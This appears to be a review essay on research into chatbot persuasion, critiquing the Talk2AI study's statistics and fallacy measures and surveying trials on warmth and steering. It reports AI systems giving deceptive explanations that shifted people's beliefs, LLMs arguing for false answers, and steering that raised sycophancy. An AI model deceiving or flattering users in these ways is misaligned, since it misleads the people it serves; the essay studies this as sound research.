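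SHAP values explain how a random forest makes its predictions, but they don't necessarily show what makes people change their minds. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that even with two features, Shapley values (the method behind SHAP) can make an irrelevant feature look relevant unless the researcher knows the causal relationships between the features.

Rankings of features can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are correlated, no method can rank all of them faithfully and still give the same ranking each time the model is retrained. SHAP rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Some features in Talk2AI plausibly overlap. For example, one of its two items on agreeableness is about whether a person generally trusts others, which may well go along with trusting LLMs. Trust in LLMs probably belongs near the top,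 because it was also important in a different kind of model, but the order of the traits below it is much less certain.

### The forest may have recognised people

Cross-validation can make a forest look more accurate than it is if the same person appears in both the training and the test data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with a hypothetical attempt to diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy participants walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, so walking speed is a poor guide to a new person's health. But if each participant has ten recordings and the researchers split them at random, a program can learn that anyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. It will then classify every test recording correctly, because it has learned to recognise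 the participants.

Saeb and colleagues found the same problem in real data from people carrying smartphones. They used a random forest to classify whether a person was walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities, based on data from the phone's motion sensors. Its error rate was 2 per cent with two participants and recordings split at random, but 27 per cent when they tested it on a person whose data was not used in training.

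Carrillo and colleagues do not say whether their five-fold cross-validation kept each person's sessions together. If they treated each session as a separate case and split the cases at random, more than 99 per cent of test cases would have had at least one other session by the same person in the training data. Age, education, household size and several personality scores together identify most people almost uniquely. A forest could therefore predict a person's answer in week three from their answers in weeks one, two and four.

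This would inflate *R*² and also make traits look more important than text, even if neither was related to persuasion. A person's traits stay the same from week to week in the data, so the forest can use them to identify that person, while text features change with every conversation. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that persuasion depends more on stable traits than on passing features of the conversation, so this needs checking. The data and code are public, and rerunning the forest with each person's four sessions in the same fold should not take long.

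Saeb and colleagues' simulations suggest that the problem shrinks as the number of participants grows, though they included at most 32 people. Keeping each participant's data in the same fold would not remove all of the optimism. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* warns that researchers use information from the test data whenever they try something on it. Carrillo and colleagues chose their features by cross-validated *R*² and then reported the same measure for those features.

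### Personal baselines

A mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person their own baseline, deals with repeated answers more openly. For each of the four numerical questions, Carrillo and colleagues fitted the equation

*Yᵢₜ* = *β₀* + *βₜt* + *Xᵢβ* + *Zᵢₜγ* + *tZᵢₜδ* + *uᵢ* + *εᵢₜ*

Its parts are:

- *Yᵢₜ*: the answer of person *i* in week *t*.
- *β₀* and *βₜ*: the starting level and the change per week when the other terms are zero.
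- *Xᵢ*: characteristics whose role the model holds constant over time, including the assigned model and topic, age, education, finances, trust in LLMs and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking). The weights *β* show how strongly each one goes with the answer.
- *Zᵢₜ*: features whose role may change over the weeks, including fallacies, emotional wording, repetition and message length. The five personality traits are also in this group, although they describe the person and not the conversation. The weights are *γ*.
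- *δ*: the change in each of those weights per week.
- *uᵢ*: the personal baseline, or how far a person's answers lie above or below what the rest of the equation predicts, in every week alike.
- *εᵢₜ*: whatever remains.

Suppose that in the first week, counted as week 0, one more unit of joyful wording is associated with 1 extra point of opinion change. If *δ* is 0.5, the association grows to 1.5 points in the second week, 2 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth.

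This resembles the test for moderation described at the start, but it has no *T* to separate people who talked to a chatbot from people who did not, because everyone in Talk2AI talked to one. Without that comparison, the *δ* weights can show that a feature's link with the answers grows or weakens over four weeks, but not that the feature makes the chatbot more persuasive.

The next table compares the *R*² of the forest with that of the mixed-effects model, first for the fixed factors alone (everything except the personal baselines) and then with the baselines added.

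| Outcome | Random forest | Fixed factors | Fixed factors and personal baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Self-reported opinion change | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Conviction | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Donation question | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The measured traits and text features together explain 17 per cent of the variation in opinion change. Another 38 per cent comes from unmeasured stable differences between people, and the remaining 45 per cent from differences between one person's sessions.

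The stable differences might equally reflect how easily people are persuaded or how they use a slider. If two participants have the same traits and similar conversations, but one answers around 70 every week and the other around 30, the first may have been persuaded more or may just prefer high numbers. One way to find out would be to ask both how much a dull, neutral text had changed their opinion.

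The forest explained about twice as much as the fixed factors, and four times as much for the donation question. If anything, the comparison understates the difference, because Carrillo and colleagues tested the forest on held-out data but calculated the mixed-effects figures on the data used to fit that model. They say forests can capture curved relationships and combinations of variables that a linear model misses. The same gap would also appear if the forest identified people from their other sessions.

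They also take the agreement between the two methods as a sign of robustness. Both ranked the outcomes in the same order and found trust important. However, the forest's feature selection helped determine which predictors went into the mixed-effects model, and both methods used the same answers from the same people. Their agreement makes it less likely that the link between trust and reported change is a quirk of one statistical method, but it doesn't address problems with the questions or the sample.

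The results for separate models and topics are weaker still. For opinion change, the fixed factors explained 26 per cent of the variation among Claude's users and 23 per cent among DeepSeek's. Carrillo and colleagues infer that persuasiveness depends on how a model's style interacts with the user and the topic. But *R*² does not measure persuasion, because if a chatbot changed everyone's opinion by exactly 80 points, there would be no variation to explain.

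The figures for all four models are also higher than the 17 per cent for the whole sample. The predictors may work differently for each model, but smaller groups would produce higher figures even if they didn't. With about 190 people per model, 20 personal characteristics unrelated to the answers would still appear to explain about a tenth of the differences between people, compared with less than 3 per cent in the whole sample.

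### Trust and susceptibility

Carrillo and colleagues describe susceptible people as more trusting of LLMs, more agreeable, more extraverted, and higher in need for cognition. A high need for cognition does not fit the idea of a gullible user. In the elaboration likelihood model, people who enjoy thinking are more likely to examine arguments and should be persuaded mainly by good ones. If they report more change after talking to a chatbot, they may simply have learned more.

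The meaning of "trust" is also not entirely clear. The score comes from the Trust-In-LLMs Index, which De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. Among 1,000 Americans, six items formed two separate factors, closeness to LLMs and reliance on them, whereas in Talk2AI seven items formed a single score. A person's score could be high because they like confiding in chatbots or because they expect accurate answers, and these might lead to persuasion in different ways. A link between closeness and perceived humanness would not be very surprising, since the questionnaire asked whether people felt at ease sharing their ideas with LLMs.

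Participants filled in this questionnaire in all four waves, but the statistical model treats trust as a fixed trait. If the trust score includes answers from later waves, part of the link could arise because people who found the first conversation convincing came to trust LLMs more.

Even if the link is entirely real, it is far too weak to justify "only". The fixed factors explain 17 per cent of the variation in reported change, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. Two people whose predicted changes are one SD above and one SD below the average prediction would differ by about 26 points on average, but the answers of people with the same profile also vary, with an SD of about 28 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, the person predicted to be less susceptible would report more change than the other about a quarter of the time.

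To show that only susceptible people are persuaded, researchers would have to estimate the chatbot's effect on everyone else and find that it was close to zero. They would need a control group and a measure of trust taken before the first conversation. Suppose conviction fell by 8 points among trusting people and 5 points among sceptical people who talked to a chatbot, but by 1 point among both kinds of people in the control group. The chatbot's effects would be 7 and 4 points, so trusting people would be more susceptible, but sceptical people would have been persuaded too. Talk2AI does not rule out this pattern.

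Carrillo and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title, writing that chatbots may be better at changing how people see the conversation than at changing lasting beliefs or costly actions. They infer this partly because humanness was the easiest outcome to predict and the donation question the hardest. This inference has the same weakness as the comparison between models, because an outcome can change a lot and still be hard to predict.

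### The people who stayed

Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, 770 (29 per cent) completed it and met the quality criteria. Some of the others may never have started, but people who return for a fourth conversation are probably more patient with chatbots than most.

This selection can distort the link between trust and reported change, as well as the averages. If people stay because they either trust LLMs or found their first conversation unusually convincing, the remaining sceptics will be those the chatbot impressed, and the link will look weaker than it is among everyone who started. If sceptics stay mainly for unrelated reasons, such as a sense of duty, while trusting people stay only when the chatbot impresses them, the link will look stronger than it is. Comparing the first-week answers of people who stayed with those of people who left would help show which is more likely.

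Carrillo and colleagues list as limitations the self-reported outcomes, the imaginary donation, the fixed schedule of ten turns a week, the automated classification of the text, the single country, and the choice of four models that newer ones will replace. They suggest that future studies use real decisions with money at stake, later follow-ups, freer and longer conversations, and human checks of the text measures. They do not mention the missing control group or the lack of a measurement before the first session among the limitations.

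## Fallacies and emotional wording in the transcripts

In Talk2AI, traits such as trust in LLMs predicted people's answers better than the text of their conversations did. Fallacies and emotional wording may have little to do with persuasion, but poor measurement can also make a feature that matters look unimportant. Computer programs produced all the text measures, and Carrillo and colleagues report no check by human readers.

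### From an Italian message to a fallacy label

Mistral Small 3.2, a language model, first translated every message from Italian into English, which can change an argument. For example, the Italian word "quindi" can mean "therefore", but it can also fill a pause, like the English "so". If the filler is translated as "therefore", two separate remarks become an inference.

Carrillo and colleagues then ran each message through a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifier's developer had trained it on LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 fallacious arguments from *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022). It scores each message for 13 types of fallacy. It also has a "miscellaneous" label, which Carrillo and colleagues left out because it never applied. The table shows an invented message for each type and the minimum score at which the researchers counted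 a message as fallacious.

| Type | Invented message | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | You ask if the vaccine is safe, but hospitals are short of nurses. | 0.8 |
| False cause | Marks fell after the school bought tablets, so the tablets did it. | 0.8 |
| Logic | Anxious pupils avoid maths. Luca avoids maths, so he is anxious. | 0.5 |
| Appeal to emotion | Picture your children in the flood. How can you doubt this plan? | 0.8 |
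| Circular reasoning | This website is reliable because it only publishes reliable news. | 0.8 |
| Intentional | Nobody has proved that the cure fails, so it works. | 0.5 |
| Faulty generalisation | My two cousins hate algebra. Young people can't stand it. | 0.8 |
| False dilemma | Either we ban cars or we give up on the climate. | 0.8 |
| Ad hominem | She flies on holiday, so ignore her figures on emissions. | 0.8 |
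| Ad populum | Millions of people take this supplement, so it must work. | 0.8 |
| Credibility | A famous actor calls the vaccine dangerous, so it is. | 0.8 |
| Extension | You want less homework? So children should learn nothing at all. | 0.5 |
| Equivocation | Scientists call it a theory, and a theory is just a guess. | 0.2 |

In the example on the classifier's Hugging Face page, *distilbert-base-fallacy-classification*, the sentence "We know that the earth is flat because it looks and feels flat" scores 0.951 for circular reasoning, 0.015 for logic and less than 0.01 for everything else. The scores always add up to 1. Carrillo and colleagues counted a message as fallacious if its highest score reached the minimum for that type of fallacy, and as neutral otherwise.

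The classifier has no label for "no fallacy", so its scores add up to 1 even for a sound argument or a message with no argument. For example, during the first three turns, Talk2AI offered users ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" That question can't be a fallacy, but the classifier still divides its scores among the fallacy labels. A high score therefore means that one type fits much better than the others, not that the message probably contains a fallacy.

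The minimum scores were meant to reduce this problem. Carrillo and colleagues set them from the distribution of scores for each type, not by comparing labels with human judgements. Because the minimums differ by type, the types are also hard to compare. A message with a top score of 0.75 for relevance counts as neutral, while one with a top score of 0.25 for equivocation counts as fallacious.

### Fallacies in one message out of six

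The classifier flagged fallacies in 17 per cent of the users' messages and 14.5 per cent of the models', or about 1.7 and 1.5 messages per ten-turn session. Most of the models' fallacies were fallacies of relevance, false cause or logic. Users' fallacies were more varied and included many more appeals to emotion, as well as more circular reasoning and intentional fallacies.

The fallacies also varied by model and topic. DeepSeek had the most fallacies of relevance and false cause, Mistral had the most fallacies of logic, and GPT-4o had the most appeals to emotion. Fallacies of relevance were most common in conversations about climate change, and false cause was most common in conversations about math anxiety.

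The low minimum score for logic may have made that type look more common than it is. It can't explain how common the other two types looked, because their scores had to reach 0.8. But relevance is hard to measure one message at a time, because it depends on what the message is replying to. The invented message about nurses would be a good answer to a question about waiting times.

The hidden instructions in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) may have made this worse. The models were told never to let the user change the subject. When a user drifts off, a reply that returns to climate change is relevant to the assigned topic, but a program given little other text could classify it as a change of subject. The models also had to point out the user's fallacies in the first turn, so a chatbot that repeated a bad argument to criticise it could be flagged for the user's mistake.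 Any conversation about math anxiety will also contain many sentences about what causes what, and some may resemble the training examples of false cause without being fallacious.

The models were also more likely than users to repeat the same type of fallacy from one message to the next. This is partly because the models' fallacies were concentrated in a few types. If a speaker used three types equally often, two fallacies in a row would match by chance a third of the time, compared with a thirteenth of the time for 13 types. Concentration does not explain why the models also repeated types they rarely used, such as circular reasoning. The models may have tended to argue in the same ways, or the classifier may have repeatedly mislabeled a harmless feature of their style as a fallacy.

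### How accurate such labels are

The classifier's documentation gives no accuracy figure. It does show that the training data consisted of about 1,950 examples, or roughly 150 per type.

Tests of other programs on the same collection suggest the task is difficult. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tested six much larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Given only a list of the fallacy names, the models picked the right type for 56 to 63 per cent of the examples. o4-mini did best, at 74 per cent, when its prompt included typical patterns and similar labelled examples. Accuracy was on average 22 per cent lower for types that depend heavily on context, including relevance, emotional appeals and equivocation. A classifier trained on LOGIC could do better or worse than these models.

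An example from Papadopulos and colleagues shows why fallacies are hard to label consistently. A teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who finished a hard assignment. The professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students will stop working hard. The label in LOGIC is extension fallacy, because the professor exaggerates the proposal. When Papadopulos and colleagues prompted four models to analyse the argument in steps, one gave the same label, and the others gave faulty generalisation, false cause and logic.

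People have trouble with these categories too. *The Search for Agreement on Logical Fallacy Annotation of an Infodemic* (2022) reports that it was hard to get human annotators to apply fallacy labels consistently. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) sorts LOGIC's types into four broader groups but leaves out relevance, logic and intentional fallacies, because it was mostly unclear where the examples belonged. Two of the omitted types are among the three that dominate the models' messages in Talk2AI.

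All the LOGIC figures measure how well a program identifies the type of a known fallacy. They don't measure whether it can tell a fallacy from a sound argument, since LOGIC contains only fallacies. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) had to add sound sentences from a different collection to test that. Most of LOGIC's examples also come from quiz and teaching websites, where they are short and meant to be recognisable. Replies in Talk2AI were about 100 words long and often mixed argument with advice, questions and praise.

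Current models would probably do better with an explicit "no fallacy" option. Papadopulos and colleagues also tested o4-mini on Reddit comments with eight labels, including "no fallacy", and it chose the correct label 83 per cent of the time. Since the Talk2AI conversations are public, other researchers could relabel them this way and include the preceding messages.

### More false alarms than fallacies

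Even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the messages it flags if fallacies are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 messages contain a fallacy, and that the classifier catches 70 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 per cent of the other messages (its specificity). It then flags 160 messages, 70 with a fallacy and 90 without. That is 16 per cent of all messages, which is close to the rates in Talk2AI, but only 44 per cent of the flags are correct.

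The same arithmetic works backwards. If *f* is the share of messages flagged and *a* is the share of sound messages flagged by mistake, the true share of fallacious messages is

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (0.7 − *a*)

as long as the sensitivity is 70 per cent. The next table applies this to the Talk2AI rates.

| Specificity | True rate among users | True rate among models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
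| 90% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 86% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that LLMs commit fallacies about as often as people do, and contrast this with the idea that LLMs are superior reasoners. Their conclusion would be roughly right if the fallacy detection had a specificity of 95 per cent. At 86 per cent, users would commit six times as many fallacies as the models, and almost all of the fallacies flagged in the models' text would be false positives. The specificity could also differ between users and models, because they write so differently.

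False alarms also make it harder to tell whether fallacies affect persuasion, which the researchers tested using the number of flags per session. In the example with 70 and 90 per cent, if fallacies occur at random, the number of flags in a ten-message session has a correlation of only 0.49 with the true number of fallacies. A true correlation of 0.20 between fallacies and opinion change would then appear as about 0.10, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many sessions. A weak result for fallacies in Talk2AI is therefore poor evidence that they don't affect persuasion.

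### Scoring emotional wording

Carrillo and colleagues measured emotional wording separately from appeals to emotion, which are a kind of argument. They used a program called EmoAtlas, which scores a text for anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust, using lists of words that people associate with each emotion. For each session, they calculated one score per emotion for all of the user's messages and another for all of the chatbot's.

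Each score is a *z*-score, which compares the number of words linked to an emotion with the number expected by chance. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chatbot uses 40 emotional words in a session, 13 of them linked to fear. If 18 per cent of the words on the list are linked to fear, 40 words drawn at random from it would include 7.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The score is (13 − 7.2) / 2.4, or about 2.4, so the chatbot used more fear-linked words than expected by chance.

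Suppose the chatbot writes four times as much with the same mix of words. It uses 160 emotional words, 52 of them linked to fear. The expected number of fear words is 28.8 and the standard deviation is about 4.9, so the score rises to 4.8 only because the text is longer. The regression in Talk2AI accounts for the length of the user's opening message and final written answer, but not for the length of the whole conversation. A link between users' emotion scores and their opinion change could therefore be partly due to engaged users writing more.

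The topic also affects the scores. Even a calm ten-turn conversation about math anxiety will include the word "anxiety", and one about climate change will include droughts and floods. The trust score counts words that people associate with trust, such as "honest", whoever or whatever they describe, so it doesn't measure whether the user trusts the chatbot.

### Links with the answers

Carrillo and colleagues report that some fallacy and emotion measures were significant predictors in their mixed-effects models. The article doesn't give the size or direction of these links, or how they changed over the four weeks, and refers to supplementary tables instead. Significance alone doesn't show that the links are strong, because with 3,080 sessions a correlation of about 0.04 can be significant, and it would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in people's answers.

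The article does report some links for individual models. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, reported opinion change was related to disgust in the chatbot's wording and joy in the user's. Answers to the donation question were related to trust in the chatbot's wording and surprise in the user's.

Such findings are easy to get by chance. There are 18 measures: eight emotions for each of two speakers, plus two fallacy counts. Each measure has one coefficient for its link with the answer and another for the weekly change in that link. Across four outcomes and four models, that makes 576 coefficients. About 29 of them would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the measures mattered. A link between disgust and persuasion that appears for only one of the four models needs to be replicated in new data.

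It is also unclear whether joy causes persuasion or results from it, since users who have just found an argument convincing may write more cheerfully. The paper's full title nevertheless describes LLMs as persuading people "via trust in AI and emotional appeals". *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, summarises earlier experiments as finding emotional messages less persuasive than logical ones, and the charity experiments by Genç and colleagues found no significant difference in donations.

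### Experiments with invalid arguments

The best-known experiment on AI and faulty reasoning used short explanations instead of conversations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Some rated news headlines and others rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system told them that the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the verdict alone or the verdict with an explanation by GPT-3.

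A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For trivia, explanations made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues had also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be right. One deceptive explanation for rejecting a true headline about Joe Biden visiting troops in Poland was that he had never visited troops there, which is false but valid. Another, for rejecting a headline about Biden's falling approval ratings, was that a conservative group had paid for the poll. This explanation is invalid because a poll can be accurate whoever pays for it.

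Deceptive explanations were less successful at making people believe false headlines when their logic was invalid than when it was valid (*β* = −0.35, *p* = 0.02). Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

The comparison between invalid and valid explanations is weak evidence for this conclusion. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. About 14 of the 28 headlines were false, which leaves only a handful with each kind of explanation. The analysis also treated every rating as independent, although many people rated the same few headlines, and this makes the *p*-values too small.

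Some of the invalid explanations were hardly arguments. GPT-3 supported a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with a remark about Hillary Clinton serving Barack Obama's third term. People could reject that without spotting a subtle fallacy. For true headlines, invalid deceptive explanations should have reduced belief less than valid ones. The reported estimate was in the opposite direction (−0.31) but not significant (*p* = 0.13), and validity made no significant difference for trivia either.

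In another analysis from the same study, GPT-4 estimated how likely the public would be to think that each explanation supported its verdict, as a measure of how logical each explanation appeared. Deceptive explanations with higher estimates changed beliefs more, while estimates of how true the explanations would seem had no significant link with belief. This is consistent with people responding to apparent support, but the researchers did not vary apparent support at random.

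Experiments on true and false answers offer indirect evidence about fallacies. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so any argument for a false answer must contain a false premise or a faulty step. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports 677 conversations in which LLMs argued for either kind of answer. The LLMs succeeded 81 per cent of the time when arguing for true answers and 71 per cent when arguing for false ones.

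The gap between true and false answers depended on how confident people were beforehand. In the first trials, where average confidence was 90 per cent, the models succeeded 82 per cent of the time with true answers and 60 per cent with false ones. In the final trials, where average confidence was 47 per cent, the figures were 81 and 78 per cent. Human persuaders, whose partners were also very confident, succeeded 59 per cent of the time with true answers and 34 per cent with false ones. People who feel sure of an answer seem better at resisting a bad case against it, perhaps because they know enough to see what is wrong. But the first and final trials may have differed in other ways, and the figures don't distinguish false premises from faulty reasoning steps.

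Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marin and colleagues, which found that people accept poorly justified arguments more readily when the arguments suit their existing attitudes. People with better scientific reasoning and more open-minded thinking were better at detecting fallacies.

If so, the effect of a fallacy should depend on which side the chatbot takes. Users may overlook a fallacy in an argument they agree with, but then they have little opinion left to change. They are more likely to notice the same fallacy in an argument against their view, and it is more likely to weaken the chatbot's case. Talk2AI did not assign its chatbots a side, so its fallacy counts combine the two situations, and an average link near zero could hide a real effect in one of them.

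### How believers resisted a debunking chatbot

Detecting a fallacy is only one way to resist an argument. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe reanalysing the transcripts from Costello and colleagues' debunking study. They combined statistical modelling with a close reading of what participants wrote, and found that resistance was central among those most invested in a conspiracy theory.

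Many of the quoted objections concern the chatbot and its sources more than its reasoning. One participant told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Another said it could not recognise nuance and would believe anything in writing. Others distrusted official sources or argued that liberals program all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues call it negative anthropomorphism when people attribute human failings such as gullibility to a machine and dismiss its arguments for that reason. Some participants were simply angry, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

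A fallacy classifier might well label some of these replies ad hominem. In a study like Talk2AI, users who resist would then have more fallacies in their messages and also report less opinion change. It would look as if the fallacies made persuasion fail, when the users' dislike of the chatbot caused both.

The transcripts also show that debunking conversations contain much besides argument. The chatbot often asked open questions and affirmed, reflected back and summarised what people had written. These are techniques of motivational interviewing, a counselling method, though the researchers' prompt had not asked for them by name. A chatbot that commits few fallacies may also use more of these techniques, so it would be hard to tell whether the sounder arguments or the techniques persuade people.

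Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversations may have strengthened the beliefs of people who resisted. The quotations don't show whether this happened, since a person may get angry without believing more strongly. But researchers could check in the original data whether belief rose more often among people who talked to the debunking chatbot than in the control group.

### Frequency and moderation

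The 14.5 per cent from Talk2AI is an uncertain estimate of how often chatbots commit fallacies. How much those fallacies change a chatbot's influence is a separate quantity, moderation, which is the coefficient *d* in the regression with a product term. A chatbot could commit a fallacy in every message while *d* was zero. Talk2AI can't be used to estimate *d* because it had no control group and didn't assign fallacies at random. The experiments give some reason to expect a negative *d* when people are confident or already disagree, but none of them measured *d* in a conversation.

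*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) comes close to the design needed, but its audience consisted of LLMs. GPT-3.5 debated 200 claims with another model for up to ten rounds, and a helper model rewrote GPT-3.5's arguments either to include fallacies or to be fair and reasonable. Fallacies succeeded 41 per cent more often than logical reasoning against GPT-3.5, and 69 per cent more often against GPT-4. Those are old models, and simulated users in Moore and colleagues' study also gave in to a persuader that only restated its claim, so the result is a poor guide to people. The helper's list of fallacies also included false information, which mixes bad logic with false facts.

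If the audience were people, the helper would have to keep the facts, length and tone of each reply the same and change only the inference. Human readers who don't know which version they are seeing could check whether it had done so. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, the study would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the versions. Measuring opinions beforehand as well would reduce that to about 470 if the two measurements correlate at 0.9. Keeping the same people in their groups for four weekly sessions would also test whether those with a stake in the topic get better at spotting fallacies, as the repetition experiments by Claypool and colleagues suggest.

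## Randomised trials of warmth, personalisation and repeated use

Talk2AI brought people back to the same chatbot every week but did not randomise how it argued, and the experiments that did randomise this lasted only one session. A trial that combines randomisation with repeated sessions can show whether a feature such as warmth matters more or less as sessions accumulate. Researchers have recently run large trials of this kind on relationship-seeking and personalisation, but their published results mostly concern how people felt about the chatbot, not whether it changed their opinions.

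### Twenty conversations at five levels of warmth

A chatbot is relationship-seeking when it invites a personal bond, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things, or showing investment in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five levels of relationship-seeking. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 conversations in all. They rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation, and on Fridays they also answered questions about attachment.

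The researchers randomised two other features. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated UK policy. In each group, half talked to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half to one that started afresh every day.

In a comparison trial with the same conditions, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a second questionnaire about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Differences in results between one session and twenty may therefore partly reflect who signs up for a month of daily conversations.

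Dropout is a much smaller concern in the month-long trial than in Talk2AI. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent took part on the final day, and dropout was similar across groups.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues did not use a prompt to make the chatbot warmer or colder. They used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. An LLM represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes this list through a series of layers, each of which changes it. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at layer 31:

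*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* is a multiplier that sets the steering strength. In a toy model with three activations, *h* might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and *v* might be (0.4, 0.6, −0.2). With *λ* = 0.5, *h* + *λv* is (2.2, −0.7, 0.4). With *λ* = −1, it is (1.6, −1.6, 0.7), which pushes the model in the opposite direction. The trial used *λ* values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it formal and impersonal.

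To find *v*, the researchers had LLMs write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one to the same message. A training procedure then adjusted *v* to reduce the quantity

−log *σ*(*dβm*)

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value of *d* is 1 when the procedure adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it, and *β* is a constant set at 0.1. The important part is *m*, which measures how far the vector favours the relationship-seeking reply. If adding the vector doubles the probability of that reply and halves the probability of the other, *m* is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, and the quantity falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Because *d* takes both values, the procedure also rewards a vector that favours the impersonal reply when subtracted.

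A steering vector keeps a chatbot's behaviour steadier than a prompt does. A prompt is text, so a later message such as "act more like a tool" can override it. The vector is applied again for every reply, whatever the user has written. When the researchers simulated such requests, prompted chatbots moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. They ran this test with *λ* at 1.5 and −1.5, which is stronger than any dose in the trial, so the trial's milder doses may be somewhat easier to override.

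A calibration study of this vector with 297 people showed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, with little loss of coherence. However, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that the effect of steering varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many target behaviours.

The vector also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at *λ* = −1.5 to 89 per cent at *λ* = 1.5. Steering controls the strength of the effect better than prompts do, but both methods change friendliness and agreement together.

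### The appeal of moderate warmth

People rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (*λ* above 0) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones (*λ* below 0), averaged over the month. They did not rate the relationship-seeking chatbots as more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points).

These averages hide a curve, because the most relationship-seeking chatbot was less appealing than the moderate one. Kirk and colleagues fitted an equation with *λ*, *λ*² and *λ*³, whose coefficients for appeal were positive for *λ* and negative for the other two. With invented coefficients, the appeal relative to the unsteered model might be 6*λ* − 3*λ*² − 2*λ*³:

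| *λ* | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative appeal | −7.0 | −3.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, the two relationship-seeking versions score an average of 6.75 points higher than the two relationship-avoiding ones, but raising the dose from 0.5 to 1 halves the gain over the unsteered model.

A *λ* of 0.5 produced the highest ratings for engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher. The researchers compare the drop in ratings at the top of the *λ* scale to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. The drop might also come from sycophancy, if people tire of a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

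The researchers also scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at a *λ* of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most appealing level.

### Enjoyment fades and attachment grows

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for relationship-avoiding ones.

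The relationship-seeking chatbots lost about 3.2 points over the month, while the impersonal ones gained 3.6. Kirk and colleagues call this narrowing gap habituation, but getting used to warmth explains less than half of it. A one-session experiment would therefore exaggerate the appeal of warmth, partly because people need time to appreciate an impersonal chatbot.

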